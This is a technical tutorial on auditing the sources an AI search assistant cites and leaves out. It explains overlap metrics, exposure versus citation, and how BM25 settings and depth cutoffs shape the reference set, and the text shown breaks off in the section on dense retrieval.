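# Choosing the Reference Retriever for Auditing an AI Assistant's Citations

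## How a reference retriever defines the evidence an assistant is judged against

Many AI assistants search the web before answering a question and cite sources in their answers. A citation audit is an outside check on those citations. Most audits check whether a cited page supports the sentence it is attached to. An audit for omissions has the harder task of checking whether the assistant left out relevant sources, and whether including them would have given the reader a different answer. The assistant's answer alone can't show this, so the auditor has to run a separate search on the same question and compare the results with what the assistant cited.

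The system that runs the separate search is the *reference retriever*. The documents it returns for a question, after any relevance check, are the *reference set*. Ideally, the auditor would use the *available evidence*, meaning all the relevant documents the assistant could have cited. Nobody has that list for a question about the open web, so the auditor uses the reference set instead, though the two can differ. If the reference retriever misses an important study, the auditor can't count that study as an omission. If it returns a document from a collection that the assistant's own search never covered, the auditor may count an omission the assistant could not have avoided.

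### One audit from question to verdict

In an invented example, someone asks an assistant whether standing desks reduce back pain. The assistant answers that they help somewhat and cites five sources. The auditor saves the question, answer and citations, then runs the question through the reference retriever and keeps the first ten results. Three of the ten are among the assistant's five sources, so the assistant left seven results uncited and cited two sources that are not on the reference list.

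Only the relevant documents among those seven count as omissions. To identify them, the auditor, or a language model reading on the auditor's behalf, labels each document for relevance (does it bear on the question?) and stance (does it support the answer, contradict it, or fall somewhere in between?). Suppose four are shop pages and furniture blogs with no evidence in them. The other three are relevant, and one of them is a trial that found no benefit. That trial is *adverse evidence*, a relevant source that counts against the assistant's answer, and leaving it out is more serious than leaving out another study that agrees. The auditor therefore records three relevant omissions, one of them adverse.

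Labelling documents as relevant takes care, because a document can be on topic without supporting the fact in question. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) studied which of several suitable sources an assistant cites, so it needed to identify documents that supported the same fact. Selvam and Ghosh fixed the facts each answer required before anyone looked at a document, then had a language model find an exact supporting quotation in the document's text. Of 1,465 documents from the assistant's searches, 1,115 passed for at least one fact. A person later checked 113 pairs of documents that had passed this screening, and ten pairs failed because the two documents shared a topic but didn't support the same statement. An audit that counts every on-topic document as relevant will presumably make this mistake more often, and each such mistake adds a false omission to the count.

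### Four choices inside the independent search

An auditor who runs an independent search makes four decisions, whether or not the write-up mentions them.

A reference retriever defines the evidence partly through its *corpus*, the collection of documents it can search. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) built a search over the titles and abstracts of 3.16 million records from the preprint server arXiv, plus the full text of 7,703 papers. That corpus may work well for questions about machine learning, but it doesn't include a back-pain trial that appeared only in a medical journal, so no query will find the trial.

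The query also affects what a retriever finds. In the same experiment, Li and Zhao had search agents (language models that search in several rounds) look for one target paper for each of 540 questions. In one condition, they told the agent to paste in the whole question word for word. In another, they told it to write short keyword queries and reword them as it went along. The target paper appeared in the search results for 207 questions in the first condition and 476 in the second, with the same corpus and ranking formula. Some of that gain presumably comes from the repeated attempts with new words rather than from using keywords. An auditor who only pastes the user's question into a reference retriever may therefore be running the weaker of these two searches.

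The ranking rule determines which documents come first. A *lexical retriever* ranks documents by the words they share with the query. A *dense retriever* turns the query and each document into vectors (lists of numbers) and ranks documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Commercial web engines add signals such as a page's links and reputation. Two of these rules applied to the same query and corpus will generally produce different top ten results.

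Finally, the auditor must choose a *depth cutoff*, k, the rank below which the audit ignores results. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared the sources of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, with the ordinary results below them. On average, 53% of the domains the summaries drew on were outside the top ten ordinary results, and 27% were outside the top hundred. An auditor checking the same summaries would therefore find about twice as many source domains outside the reference with k = 10 as with k = 100.

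### Recall, Jaccard similarity and rank-biased overlap

*Recall at k* is the share of known relevant documents that appear in the first k results. Suppose the assistant's two extra citations in the standing-desk case are also relevant. The labels then identify eight relevant documents: three on both lists, three that only the reference retriever returned, and two that only the assistant cited. The reference retriever's ten results include six of the eight, so its recall at 10 is 6/8, or 0.75. If four of those six are in the top five, its recall at 5 is 0.5. Both figures are probably too high, because the eight exclude any relevant documents that neither search found.

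*Jaccard similarity* is the number of items two sets share, divided by the number of distinct items in both together. The assistant cited five documents, the reference retriever returned ten, and three are the same, so the score is 3/(5 + 10 − 3) = 3/12 = 0.25. Relevance doesn't affect the score, so the four useless furniture pages lower it as much as four good trials would. Because the lists differ in length, the score can't exceed 5/10, even if the reference list contains all five of the assistant's citations. It therefore helps to also report the share of the assistant's citations that appear in the reference list, which here is three out of five, or 60%.

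Neither score takes account of order within the lists. *Rank-biased overlap* (RBO), which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced, compares two ranked lists and gives the top ranks more weight. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) sets out the calculation. At each depth d, count the items that appear in the first d places of both lists and divide by d; call the result the agreement, A_d. Then take a weighted sum over all depths:

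RBO = (1 − p) × (A_1 + p·A_2 + p²·A_3 + …)

The score runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. The persistence p lies between 0 and 1. A small p puts nearly all the weight on the first few ranks, and a large p spreads it further down. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sets p to 0.9 for web results of about ten items.

RBO sums over infinitely many ranks, but real lists are finite. For AI-search citations, *Don't Measure Once* (2026) adds up only the ranks that exist and treats the result as a lower bound. The bound can be quite loose. With p at 0.9, two identical lists of ten score only 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. Anyone who reports an RBO figure should therefore state p, the depth, and how they handled the missing tail. RBO may also be a poor fit for an assistant's citations, since their order largely follows the order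 of the sentences in the answer. It is better suited to comparing two retrievers.

### A comparison with one reference: Google's top ten

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a typical comparison of this kind in *Navigating the Shift*. They wrote 100 question templates, such as "Rank the best {topic} from 1 to 10", and filled each with ten consumer topics, including smartphones, airlines and credit cards, to make 1,000 questions. They sent each question, in identical words and within the same time window, to four assistants and to Google Search. They then reduced every cited address to its registrable domain (such as forbes.com) and computed the Jaccard similarity between each assistant's domains and those in Google's top ten results.

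| Assistant | Mean overlap with Google's top ten | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.1% | 8.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.6% | 8.7% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 15.2% | 14.3% |

On more than half of the questions, GPT-4o cited no domain from Google's top ten. These are all older models now, but the design is still common: Google's index as the corpus, the user's prompt as the query, Google's ranking, and k = 10. Even "Google's top ten" can refer to more than one list. An earlier paper by the same group, *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), took its top ten from Google's Programmable Search API, an interface for software, whose results may differ from what a person sees on the results page.

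The table doesn't establish that GPT-4o missed 96% of what it should have found, and it can't be read as a ranking of assistants by how much they omit.

Some of the gap comes from the number of sources each system lists. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, collected responses from six AI search engines and from Google and Bing. The AI engines cited 3.4 domains per response on average, while the two traditional engines returned 7.3. With lists of those lengths, the Jaccard similarity cannot exceed about 0.47, even if every cited domain also appears in the traditional results. Gemini cited no website in 38% of its responses, and Grok cited none in 82%. An answer without citations scores zero, as does an answer with five excellent sources that Google ranked eleventh to fifteenth.

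There is also no agreed figure for how much overlap to expect. Chen and colleagues resampled their questions 10,000 times and found that the differences between assistants were very unlikely to be luck. That supports the order of the rows, but it doesn't show that any row is lower than it should be. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports Jaccard similarities between 0.008 and 0.034 for the domains that the two companies' AI searches displayed. It treats these figures as description only, because calling them unusually low would require a null model, meaning a calculation of the overlap one would expect anyway. Results also differ a good deal between search engines, so a different reference would have given Chen and colleagues a different table.

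Even a real difference in sources may be weak evidence of a difference in quality. Kirsten and colleagues listed the distinct concepts that came up for each question and checked how many each system covered. Google's ordinary results covered 78%, judging by titles and snippets, and the generative systems covered between 71% and 78%, from largely different pages. Ordinary search did better on vague or ambiguous questions, where a single written answer tends to settle on one interpretation. So different sources do sometimes leave the reader worse off, but the overlap score can't identify those cases.

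Other results from Chen and colleagues show some of the ways Google's sources differ from the assistants'. On a separate set of consumer-electronics questions, 34% of Google's sources were forums and other social sites, against 1% of Claude's, which leaned heavily on independent media and reviews. In another test on consumer electronics, the median page that the assistants cited was 62 to 90 days old, depending on the assistant, compared with 130 days for Google. Whether a recent review is more useful than an old forum thread depends on what the user wanted to know. In the standing-desk case, the overlap was 0.25, but an auditor would need the labels to learn that all five of the assistant's citations were relevant, that the reference retriever had missed two of them, and that the assistant had left out a trial that went against its answer.

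Rising overlap is no easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues found that, for most assistants, overlap with Google was 3 to 4 percentage points higher on questions about niche brands than on questions about famous ones. They attribute this to fewer sites covering niche products, which leaves the assistants and Google drawing on the same few. The higher overlap didn't mean that the assistants had started to rank pages the way Google does.

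### What counts as the same source

All these scores depend on when the auditor counts two entries as the same item. *Navigating the Shift*, for example, exists both as an arXiv preprint and as Chen and colleagues' workshop paper on the proceedings site ceur-ws.org. If an assistant cites the preprint and the reference retriever returns the workshop paper, the two don't match by exact URL or by domain, but they match fully by work, which counts a preprint and its published version as one. If the retriever instead returns an unrelated arXiv preprint about protein folding, matching by URL or work correctly gives no match, but matching by domain gives a perfect one.

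Counting domains rather than individual links changes the results substantially. Kirsten and colleagues found that 27% of the domains behind AI Overviews lay outside Google's top hundred, compared with more than 40% of the links. "Domain" also has two common meanings. The comparison of Baidu and Google used host domains, which treat baike.baidu.com, Baidu's encyclopedia, as a separate source from the rest of baidu.com. Chen and colleagues used registrable domains, which merge the two.

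Exact URLs need cleaning before they can be matched, because one page can have many addresses. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, removed the tracking codes that websites add to links before counting distinct pages. Matching by work takes more effort, because the auditor has to compare titles, authors or identifiers, and a journal version sometimes reports different numbers from its preprint. But it is usually the right choice for an audit of omitted evidence, because a reader who gets a trial's preprint has still found the trial. Domain matching instead shows which publishers and outlets an assistant sends its readers to.

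### Never shown, or shown and left uncited

Suppose the match is sound, the labels are right, and the no-benefit trial really is missing from the assistant's answer. It can have gone missing in two ways. Either the assistant's own search never brought it up, or the search did and the assistant didn't cite it. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, writes the relation for AI search as a product, which in plain terms is:

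P(cited) = P(exposed) × P(cited given exposed)

"Exposed" means the page became available to the model while it was composing the answer. Suppose the assistant cites the trial in one answer out of five. This could be because its search finds the trial only one time in five and the assistant always cites it when found (0.2 × 1), or because the search always finds the trial but the assistant cites it only one time in five (1 × 0.2). A better search would fix the first problem. The second is more worrying, particularly for adverse evidence. Comparing the assistant's citations with an outside reference gives only the product, 0.2, which is the same in both cases.

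A single run gives only a yes or a no, not the 0.2, and a no can be due to chance. Selvam and Ghosh had a model write its answer again from the same saved search results, and 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a given source changed.

An auditor needs the assistant's search logs to separate the two factors. *INSPIRE* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 476 open research problems from computer science and asked for up to ten earlier papers that would help. It counted a paper as relevant only if a later, successful paper had built on it, which is a narrow standard because other useful papers get no credit. The logs recorded every paper that each search returned. For Claude Opus 5, the best of the six models, no search returned a relevant paper on 17.4% of the problems; for the weakest model, the figure was 56.1%. On a scale where 1 is a perfect list, the papers that Opus 5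 saw would have allowed a score of 0.480. The papers it kept would have allowed 0.386, and the order it put them in reduced the final score to 0.284. For every model, the largest loss came from relevant papers that its searches never returned. But Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol found almost equally good papers (0.323 and 0.326) and differed in what they kept (0.269 and 0.233). An auditor who saw only the final lists could easily have blamed GPT-5.6-Sol's search.

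Better search doesn't automatically lead to better answers. When Li and Zhao switched their agents from whole questions to keywords, failures in which the target paper never appeared fell from 333 to 64, but failures in which it appeared and the agent never looked inside it rose from 67 to 277. Correct answers rose only from 96 to 133. On 175 questions, the target was among the top five results when the keyword search first showed it, but on 83 of those the agent never looked inside it.

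An auditor with logs has to decide whether a source counts as exposed when it appears in the search results or only when the model opens it. In the experiments of *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models with identical search results answered without opening any page between 2.6% and 76.0% of the time, so a model may have seen only a source's title and a few lines of its text.

An assistant is also not always at fault when it doesn't cite a source it was shown. The assistant in the study by Selvam and Ghosh retrieved a median of 12 documents per question and cited six. Among the retrieved documents, the researchers found at least 1,894 pairs that came from the same search and supported the same fact. The reader loses very little when the assistant cites only one document from such a pair.

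For commercial assistants, the logs are often incomplete. Strauss and colleagues analyzed about 14,000 answers from spring 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models had visited a median of ten pages and cited five. GPT-4o's logs showed a median of two pages visited and two cited, but 7% of its citations pointed to pages missing from those logs, so the matching medians don't show that it credited every page it visited. The researchers suspect that OpenAI trimmed the logs, though the model may also have cited some pages from memory. The second possibility would also invalidate the formula, because the product is correct only if an assistant cites nothing its search didn't show it. Without full logs, an auditor can report that the assistant didn't cite the trial, but not that it found the trial and ignored it.

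## Lexical retrieval: what BM25 finds, what it misses and how its settings matter

In the standing-desk example, the no-benefit trial counted as an omission only because the reference retriever ranked it in its top ten results. If that retriever is lexical, an auditor can work out by hand why the trial ranked where it did, because the score comes from counting words. The standard scoring formula, BM25, dates from the 1990s and is still a common baseline in retrieval research.

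### How BM25 scores a document

Rereading every document for every query would take too long, so a search program builds an *inverted index* in advance. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists the documents that contain each word, along with how often the word occurs in each document. The program usually drops very common words such as "the" and strips word endings, so that "desk" and "desks" match. It processes each query the same way, looks up the remaining words, and scores the documents listed for them.

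For each query word t, BM25 multiplies the word's rarity by a factor that depends on how often it occurs in the document, and then adds up the results. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, give the version that the open-source search library Lucene uses:

score = sum over all query words of IDF(t) × tf / (tf + K)

K = k1 × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg)

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

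Inverse document frequency (IDF) measures how rare a word is. N is the number of documents in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of 100,000 documents, a word found in 20,000 of them has an IDF of 1.6, and a word found in only 100 has an IDF of 6.9. In the standing-desk question, "desk" will therefore probably count for more than "back". Stanford NLP's textbook page *Okapi BM25* also gives an older version without the added 1, in which a word found in more than half the documents has a negative weight.

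The number of times the word occurs in the document is tf. The fraction tf / (tf + K) rises with each repetition but never reaches 1, which is called saturation. The setting k1 controls how soon the gains level off. In a document of average length, K equals k1. With k1 = 0.9, one occurrence gives 0.53, five give 0.85 and fifty give 0.98, so further repetition soon adds little. With k1 = 25, the same counts give 0.04, 0.17 and 0.67.

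The setting b, between 0 and 1, controls how much BM25 lowers a long document's score, based on the document's length L relative to the corpus average L_avg. At b = 0, length has no effect, and at b = 1, a document twice as long needs twice as many occurrences of each query term to get the same score.

Suppose a word occurs five times in each of two documents, one of average length and one ten times longer. With k1 = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the defaults in the research toolkits Anserini and Pyserini, K is 0.9 for the shorter document and 4.14 for the longer one. With k1 = 25 and b = 1, K is 25 for the shorter document and 250 for the longer one.

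| Settings | Factor at average length | Factor at ten times the length | Long document's handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 = 0.9, b = 0.4 | 0.847 | 0.547 | about 1.5 times |
| k1 = 25, b = 1 | 0.167 | 0.020 | 8.5 times |

The larger handicap on the long document in the second row can change the ranking. The lower numbers alone can't, because dividing every score by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. If the long document used the word 30 times instead of five, its factor would be 0.879 under the default settings, which puts it ahead of the short document. Under the other settings it would be 0.107, which puts it behind. At b = 1 the factor depends only on how densely the word occurs, and 30 occurrences in a document ten times as long are less dense than five in the short one.

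Whether the second ranking is better depends on why the document is long. Strong length normalisation lowers the score of a web page filled out with menus and reader comments, but it also lowers the score of a systematic review that covers a dozen treatments for back pain, whose chapter on standing desks may be the best evidence available.

### Relevant sources that use other words

A trial titled "Height-adjustable workstations and lumbar discomfort" shares no word with the question "Do standing desks reduce back pain?" If the index holds only titles, BM25 gives the trial a score of zero. A larger depth cutoff won't help, because BM25 returns only documents that share at least one word with the query. Indexing the full text probably would help, since "back pain" is likely to appear somewhere in it, but one or two weak matches may still leave the trial far down the list.

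Researchers call this problem *vocabulary mismatch*. Even a spelling difference can cause it, since stripping word endings doesn't turn "tumour" into "tumor". Across languages, almost nothing matches except names and numbers. For a multilingual benchmark, *JevGPT* (2026) ran its BM25 baseline on English translations of the documents. An auditor who wants to count a Spanish trial as available evidence has to translate either the trial or the query.

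Vocabulary mismatch is a particular problem when searching for adverse evidence, because people who promote a product and people who study its harms often use different words. Someone who asks whether detox teas are safe is using the sellers' term, while a case report of liver injury may name only the plant. When both sides use the same words, BM25 does little to rank one above the other, because it counts only the words in the query. For example, "standing desks do not reduce back pain" scores almost the same with or without "not".

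*GreekBarRetrieval* (2026), a benchmark for searching Greek statutes, suggests how much a query's wording can matter. BM25's recall at 100 was 0.36 with the original queries and 0.60 after a language model reworded them. Tuning k1 and b on the original queries raised recall only to 0.41, even though the researchers picked the best values on the same questions they used for testing. With the reworded queries, the settings that were best for recall at 100 lowered recall at 10 from 0.30 to 0.25. An auditor who plans to read ten results should therefore be wary of settings chosen for recall at 100.

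Yang and colleagues address the mismatch by using a language model to add terms to both documents and queries. Each document gets likely search terms before indexing, and each query gets words that a relevant document would probably contain. The system then discards terms that are too common to distinguish documents, as well as query terms that are not in the index. On ten retrieval benchmarks, BM25 with these additions had better average results than the dense retrievers and search agents in the comparison.

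They also told the model not to guess the answer when expanding a query, because a guessed name would steer the search towards one candidate. An auditor needs the same rule. Adding "lumbar discomfort" to the standing-desk query widens the search, but adding "proven benefits" would skew the reference set towards one side of the argument.

### Inspecting and rerunning a BM25 ranking

If an AI company disputes an omission, an auditor who used BM25 can list the words that matched and show how much each one added to the score. The auditor can also give the company the index so it can rerun the search. An auditor can do neither with a commercial engine whose ranking rule is secret.

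Rerunning BM25 can reproduce its rankings exactly. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) recomputed their BM25 rankings for 11,505 questions over three collections and got the same top 50 for every question. They had specified everything that affects the result, including the 43 common words they removed. Rankings can change between runs when two documents have equal scores and the program orders them arbitrarily. In *Repeatability Corner Cases in Document Ranking* (2018), such ties made one BM25 quality score vary only between 0.1405 and 0.1408. Ordering tied documents by their identifiers removed the variation but made BM25 searches about 20% slower. Exact reruns also require a fixed corpus, because adding or removing documents changes every word's rarity and the average document length.

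BM25 also finds some documents that newer retrievers miss. Irankhah and Arif tested BM25 and the dense retriever E5-large-v2 on 3,452 questions from Natural Questions, counting a success when a system placed at least one relevant passage in its top ten. E5 succeeded on 2,959 questions and BM25 on 1,600, but E5 failed on 63 questions where BM25 succeeded. On a smaller set of financial questions, E5 failed on 38 of the 306 questions where BM25 succeeded, or about one in eight.

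### BrowseComp-Plus: a hard test with known evidence

To measure recall, researchers need questions whose relevant documents they already know. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) builds such a collection from BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. One question asks which school an unnamed artist mentioned in an interview. It identifies the artist's home town only by its population and by when the current spelling of the town's name appeared, around 1316.

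The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer, and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. This produced usable pages for 1,005 questions. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages. They marked the passage that supported each clue and judged whether the documents together were enough to answer the whole question. If the documents were not enough, the annotators searched the web for at least 20 minutes before giving up. The 830 questions that passed had an average of 6.1 evidence documents each.

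The corpus also needed documents that look relevant but aren't. To get them, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and collected up to 100 Google results for each. After they removed duplicates, the corpus had 100,195 documents.

Chen, Ma and colleagues then used each full question as a single query and measured how many of the evidence documents each retriever returned. The BM25 figures are for the default settings, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a large dense retriever.

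| Retriever | Recall at 5 | Recall at 100 | Recall at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 14.5% | 47.7% | 76.7% |

Even at a depth of 1,000, BM25 missed about 86% of the known evidence. Judged on this table alone, it would be a poor choice of reference.

The gap narrowed when language models wrote the queries. GPT-5 searched about 23 times per question and got five results each time. With BM25, it found 61.7% of the evidence and answered 55.9% of questions correctly, compared with 79.0% and 70.1% with the dense retriever. BM25 handles questions like the one about the artist badly as single queries, because they describe people and places without naming them. A model that searches repeatedly can work out the name of the town and then search for it.

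Each question in BrowseComp-Plus has a single correct answer, and o3 and the annotators looked for pages that support it. The recall figures therefore measure how well a retriever finds confirming evidence. An omission audit needs a retriever that can find the trial contradicting an assistant's answer, and the recall figures are very weak evidence of whether it can.

### How much of the failure was due to the settings

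In 2026, several groups re-examined whether lexical search was as weak as such results suggested. *Boolean queries are all you need?* (2026) counts four papers on the subject from May alone. Document length explains much of BM25's weakness on BrowseComp-Plus, because the documents average 5,179 words and the default settings suit much shorter texts.

In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) gave the search tool to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and changed only how BM25 indexed and scored the documents. Recall here is the share of evidence documents that any of the agent's searches on a question returned.

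| BM25 setup | Recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| k1 = 0.9, b = 0.4, full documents | 36.6% | 25.9% |
| k1 = 3.8, b = 0.87, full documents | 60.1% | 44.3% |
| k1 = 10, b = 1, full documents | 64.7% | 50.6% |
| k1 = 0.9, b = 0.4, first 512 tokens only | 64.2% | 51.3% |

On full documents, default BM25 had the lowest recall of the five retrievers in the study, and BM25 with k1 = 10 and b = 1 had the highest. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which looked much better in the earlier table, reached 57.0%.

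The comparison slightly favors BM25. Meng and colleagues found the values 10 and 1 by trying many combinations on the same 830 questions they used for testing, since the benchmark has no separate tuning set, and they warn readers about this. Stanford NLP advises choosing settings on one collection and testing on another. The second row of the table nearly meets that standard, because its values, 3.8 and 0.87, came from earlier work on a different collection of web documents. They still produced most of the gain. Meng and colleagues also found that a wide range of k1 values worked well, so the improvement doesn't depend on one exact value.

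The last row shows that shortening the documents can help as much as changing the formula. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and 512 of them make up roughly the first page of a document. Keeping only those tokens probably worked so well because, for 86.5% of the questions, the first 512 tokens of at least one relevant document contain the answer. The agent also read only the first 512 tokens of each result. In a medical paper, the finding that contradicts an assistant's answer may well come later.

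A safer way to reduce the effect of length is to split documents into passages and index every passage. Meng and colleagues did this with passages of up to 250 words. With the default settings, the agent's recall was 61.6%, and it answered 57.2% of questions correctly, more than with any of the full-document setups. Part of that gain presumably came from the agent reading the matching passage instead of the document's opening.

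The settings matter much less for short texts of similar length. Irankhah and Arif searched passages with k1 = 1.5 and b = 0.75, then lowered either k1 to 1.2 or b to 0.65. On all three collections, each change made BM25 fail on less than 1.5% of the questions where it had succeeded. However, these changes were much smaller than the increase in k1 from 0.9 to 10 or 25.

The same values of k1 and b can also have different effects in different corpora. Chen, Ma and colleagues added about 9.7 million educational web pages to their corpus, and BM25's recall at 100 rose from 4.7% to 8.0%, even though the evidence now had to outrank far more documents. They suggest that a larger corpus gives better estimates of how rare each word is. Document length may also be part of the explanation. The added pages averaged roughly 1,000 tokens, compared with about 7,800 for the original documents, so they cut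 the average length by a factor of about seven. For the original documents, this has the same effect as raising k1 from 0.9 to about 3.1 and b from 0.4 to about 0.83. Those values are close to the ones in the second row of Meng and colleagues' results. An auditor who adds many short pages to a reference corpus may therefore change its BM25 rankings even if k1 and b stay the same.

### Tuning, depth, tools and models in Pi-Serini

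The highest BM25 results among these studies come from Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*. Pi-Serini is a search agent with three tools. One runs a BM25 search, stores up to 1,000 results and shows the model the top five. Another lets the model page further down the stored list, and the third opens a document. With GPT-5.5, the system answered 83.1% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, compared with 58.3% for the original combination of GPT-5 and default BM25. (The original paper gave 55.9% for those same answers; Hsu and colleagues had a different model grade them.)

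The 25-point gain can't all be credited to BM25's settings, because the system also had a greater search depth, new tools, a time limit instead of a step limit, and a newer model. The paper's comparisons separate the effects of some of these changes. In the table, "evidence returned" is the share of evidence documents that appear anywhere in the stored results, whether or not the model looked at them.

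| What changed | Model | Evidence returned | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 and b, from 0.9 and 0.4 to 25 and 1 | GPT-5.4 | 84.6% → 95.7% | 64% → 82% |
| Depth, from 5 to 1,000 results per search | GPT-5.4 | 70.5% → 95.8% | – |
| Settings, depth, tools and time limit together | GPT-5 | 61.7% → 90.5% | 58.3% → 74.6% |
| Newer model, same system | GPT-5 → GPT-5.5 | 90.5% → 94.7% | 74.6% → 83.1% |

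The first row is the cleanest evidence about tuning because everything else stayed the same, but it comes from only 100 questions. Hsu and colleagues chose the values after a search over a sample of 100 benchmark questions, so they too tuned on the benchmark they reported. The best pair in that search was k1 = 16 and b = 1, which gave almost the same results as 25 and 1. Two groups independently found that BM25 needs much stronger length normalisation on these documents.

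Returning more results per search retrieved far more of the evidence, but the model viewed little of the addition. At five results per search, the model viewed all of them, and they contained 70.5% of the evidence. At 100 results, the stored lists contained 86.2% of the evidence, and the model viewed 74.1%. At 1,000 results, the lists contained 95.8%, but the share the model viewed was no higher than at 50 results. This matters for an audit because a person or a model has to label the results. If an auditor labels only ten, it helps little that the first 1,000 contain 96% of the evidence.

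The same distinction undermines one of the paper's main comparisons. Hsu and colleagues compare Pi-Serini's 94.7% with GPT-5.5 to the 79.0% for GPT-5 with the dense retriever. But Pi-Serini ran 13.5 searches per question and its score counted up to 1,000 results from each, while the dense system received five results from each of about 22 searches. Pi-Serini's model was shown 73.6% of the evidence, which is less than the dense system's 79.0%. A fair comparison would give both retrievers the same queries and count the same number of results from each.

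No experiment in the paper isolates the effect of the tools, but the results suggest that they mattered. With GPT-5, Pi-Serini's model saw 62.7% of the evidence and the original BM25 agent saw 61.7%, but Pi-Serini's accuracy was 16 percentage points higher. Part of the difference is probably because Pi-Serini let the model open whole documents, while the original agent had only the first 512 tokens of each.

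Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, found something similar without BM25. They replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's dense retriever with ordinary command-line tools for finding exact strings in files, and the model's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 69% to 80%. They conclude that the gain didn't come mainly from finding more of the relevant documents. But searching raw files may work less well in a larger collection. On the full corpus in *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), an agent that searched files directly found at least one relevant document for 39.0% of questions, compared with 71.6% for BM25.

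The choice of model also made a large difference. With the same tuned BM25 and the same tools, accuracy ranged from 54.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 83.1% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 ran about half as many searches as GPT-5.5, and its searches returned 81.2% of the evidence, compared with 94.7% for GPT-5.5. Hsu and colleagues also noticed that Opus 4.7 tended to keep searching for a wrong candidate after the clues had stopped fitting.

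The accuracy figures are a poor guide to choosing a reference retriever, because an auditor needs to know which relevant documents the search returns near the top, rather than to answer the question. The case for tuning is still good on that measure. In Pi-Serini's comparison of settings, the share of evidence that the model saw rose from 50.7% to 70.4%.

The queries may matter more than the settings. With default settings and a depth of 1,000, BM25 returned 13.7% of the evidence when the query was the complete question. With the same settings and depth, it returned 84.6% when GPT-5.4 wrote the queries in Pi-Serini, on the smaller sample of 100 questions. These results don't show that BM25 always needs a language model's help. *SAGE* (2026) found BM25 ahead of dense retrieval on long scientific documents, but BM25 was well behind on Irankhah and Arif's short passages.

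### "BM25" names a family of baselines

An audit report that names BM25 without giving its settings leaves out information that could change its verdict. Three of the systems compared in *JevGPT* search BrowseComp-Plus with BM25, one with k1 = 25 and b = 1, another with k1 = 0.9 and b = 0.4, and the third with k1 = 1.5 and b = 0.75. On documents this long, those settings can produce quite different top tens. If an adverse trial ranks 8th under one setting and 30th under another, an audit that checks the top ten would count it as an omission under the first setting but miss it under the second.

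Two BM25 programs can return different results even with the same k1 and b. *Supporting Interoperability Between Open-Source Search Engines with the Common Index File Format* (2020) attributes such differences to how the systems process text, which variant of the formula they use, and how they break ties.

*Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the BM25 scores of BRIGHT, a benchmark with long questions that require reasoning. The first attempt, with a standard toolkit, averaged 13.7 on a 100-point ranking score, compared with 14.5 in the original paper. On one set of coding questions, it scored 4.3, compared with 7.9. The difference came from a variant of BM25 in the original code, barely documented in the original paper, that applied saturation and length normalisation to the query as well as to the documents.

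That variant matters for long queries. The standard version counts a query word each time it appears, so an auditor who pastes in a long chat message gives extra weight to any word the user repeated. The variant limits this effect, although Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that its advantage was largely specific to BRIGHT. They also tested a shortcut in Lucene that saves time by storing each document's length as one of 256 values. Using exact lengths changed the average by only 0.2 points.

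*Dhara Bench* (2026), a benchmark for texts on Indian knowledge systems, is a good model of what to report. It names the toolkit and the one text field it indexed, and explains that it removed common words and how it stripped word endings. It gives k1, b and the maximum depth of 1,000, and states that it used the original question, unchanged, as the query. It publishes its rankings so others can recalculate the scores without rebuilding the index. An audit should also report the date of the corpus, whether the index holds whole documents or passages, and how it breaks ties.

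The auditor should also choose the settings before looking at the assistant's citations. Otherwise the auditor could easily, even unintentionally, pick values that make the assistant look careless or thorough. The settings can be tuned on a separate set of questions with known relevant documents, if one is available. Without one, splitting long documents into passages makes the choice less important. The auditor can also run the audit under both the default settings and a pair meant for long documents, such as k1 = 3.8 and b = 0.87, and report any omission that appears under only one of them.

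## Dense retrieval: what embedding models rank too high and too low

Unlike BM25, a dense retriever can probably match the standing-desk question to a title like "Height-adjustable workstations and lumbar discomfort", because its training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. But its mistakes are harder to trace than BM25's, because the numbers in a vector have no plain meaning.

### From text to vector to ranking

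A dense retriever uses an *embedding model*, a neural network that turns a text into a vector. The auditor runs every document through the model once, before any search, and stores the results. When a query arrives, the model turns it into a vector of the same length, and the search program scores the documents against it. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, write the score as

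s(q, d) = h_q(q) · h_d(d)

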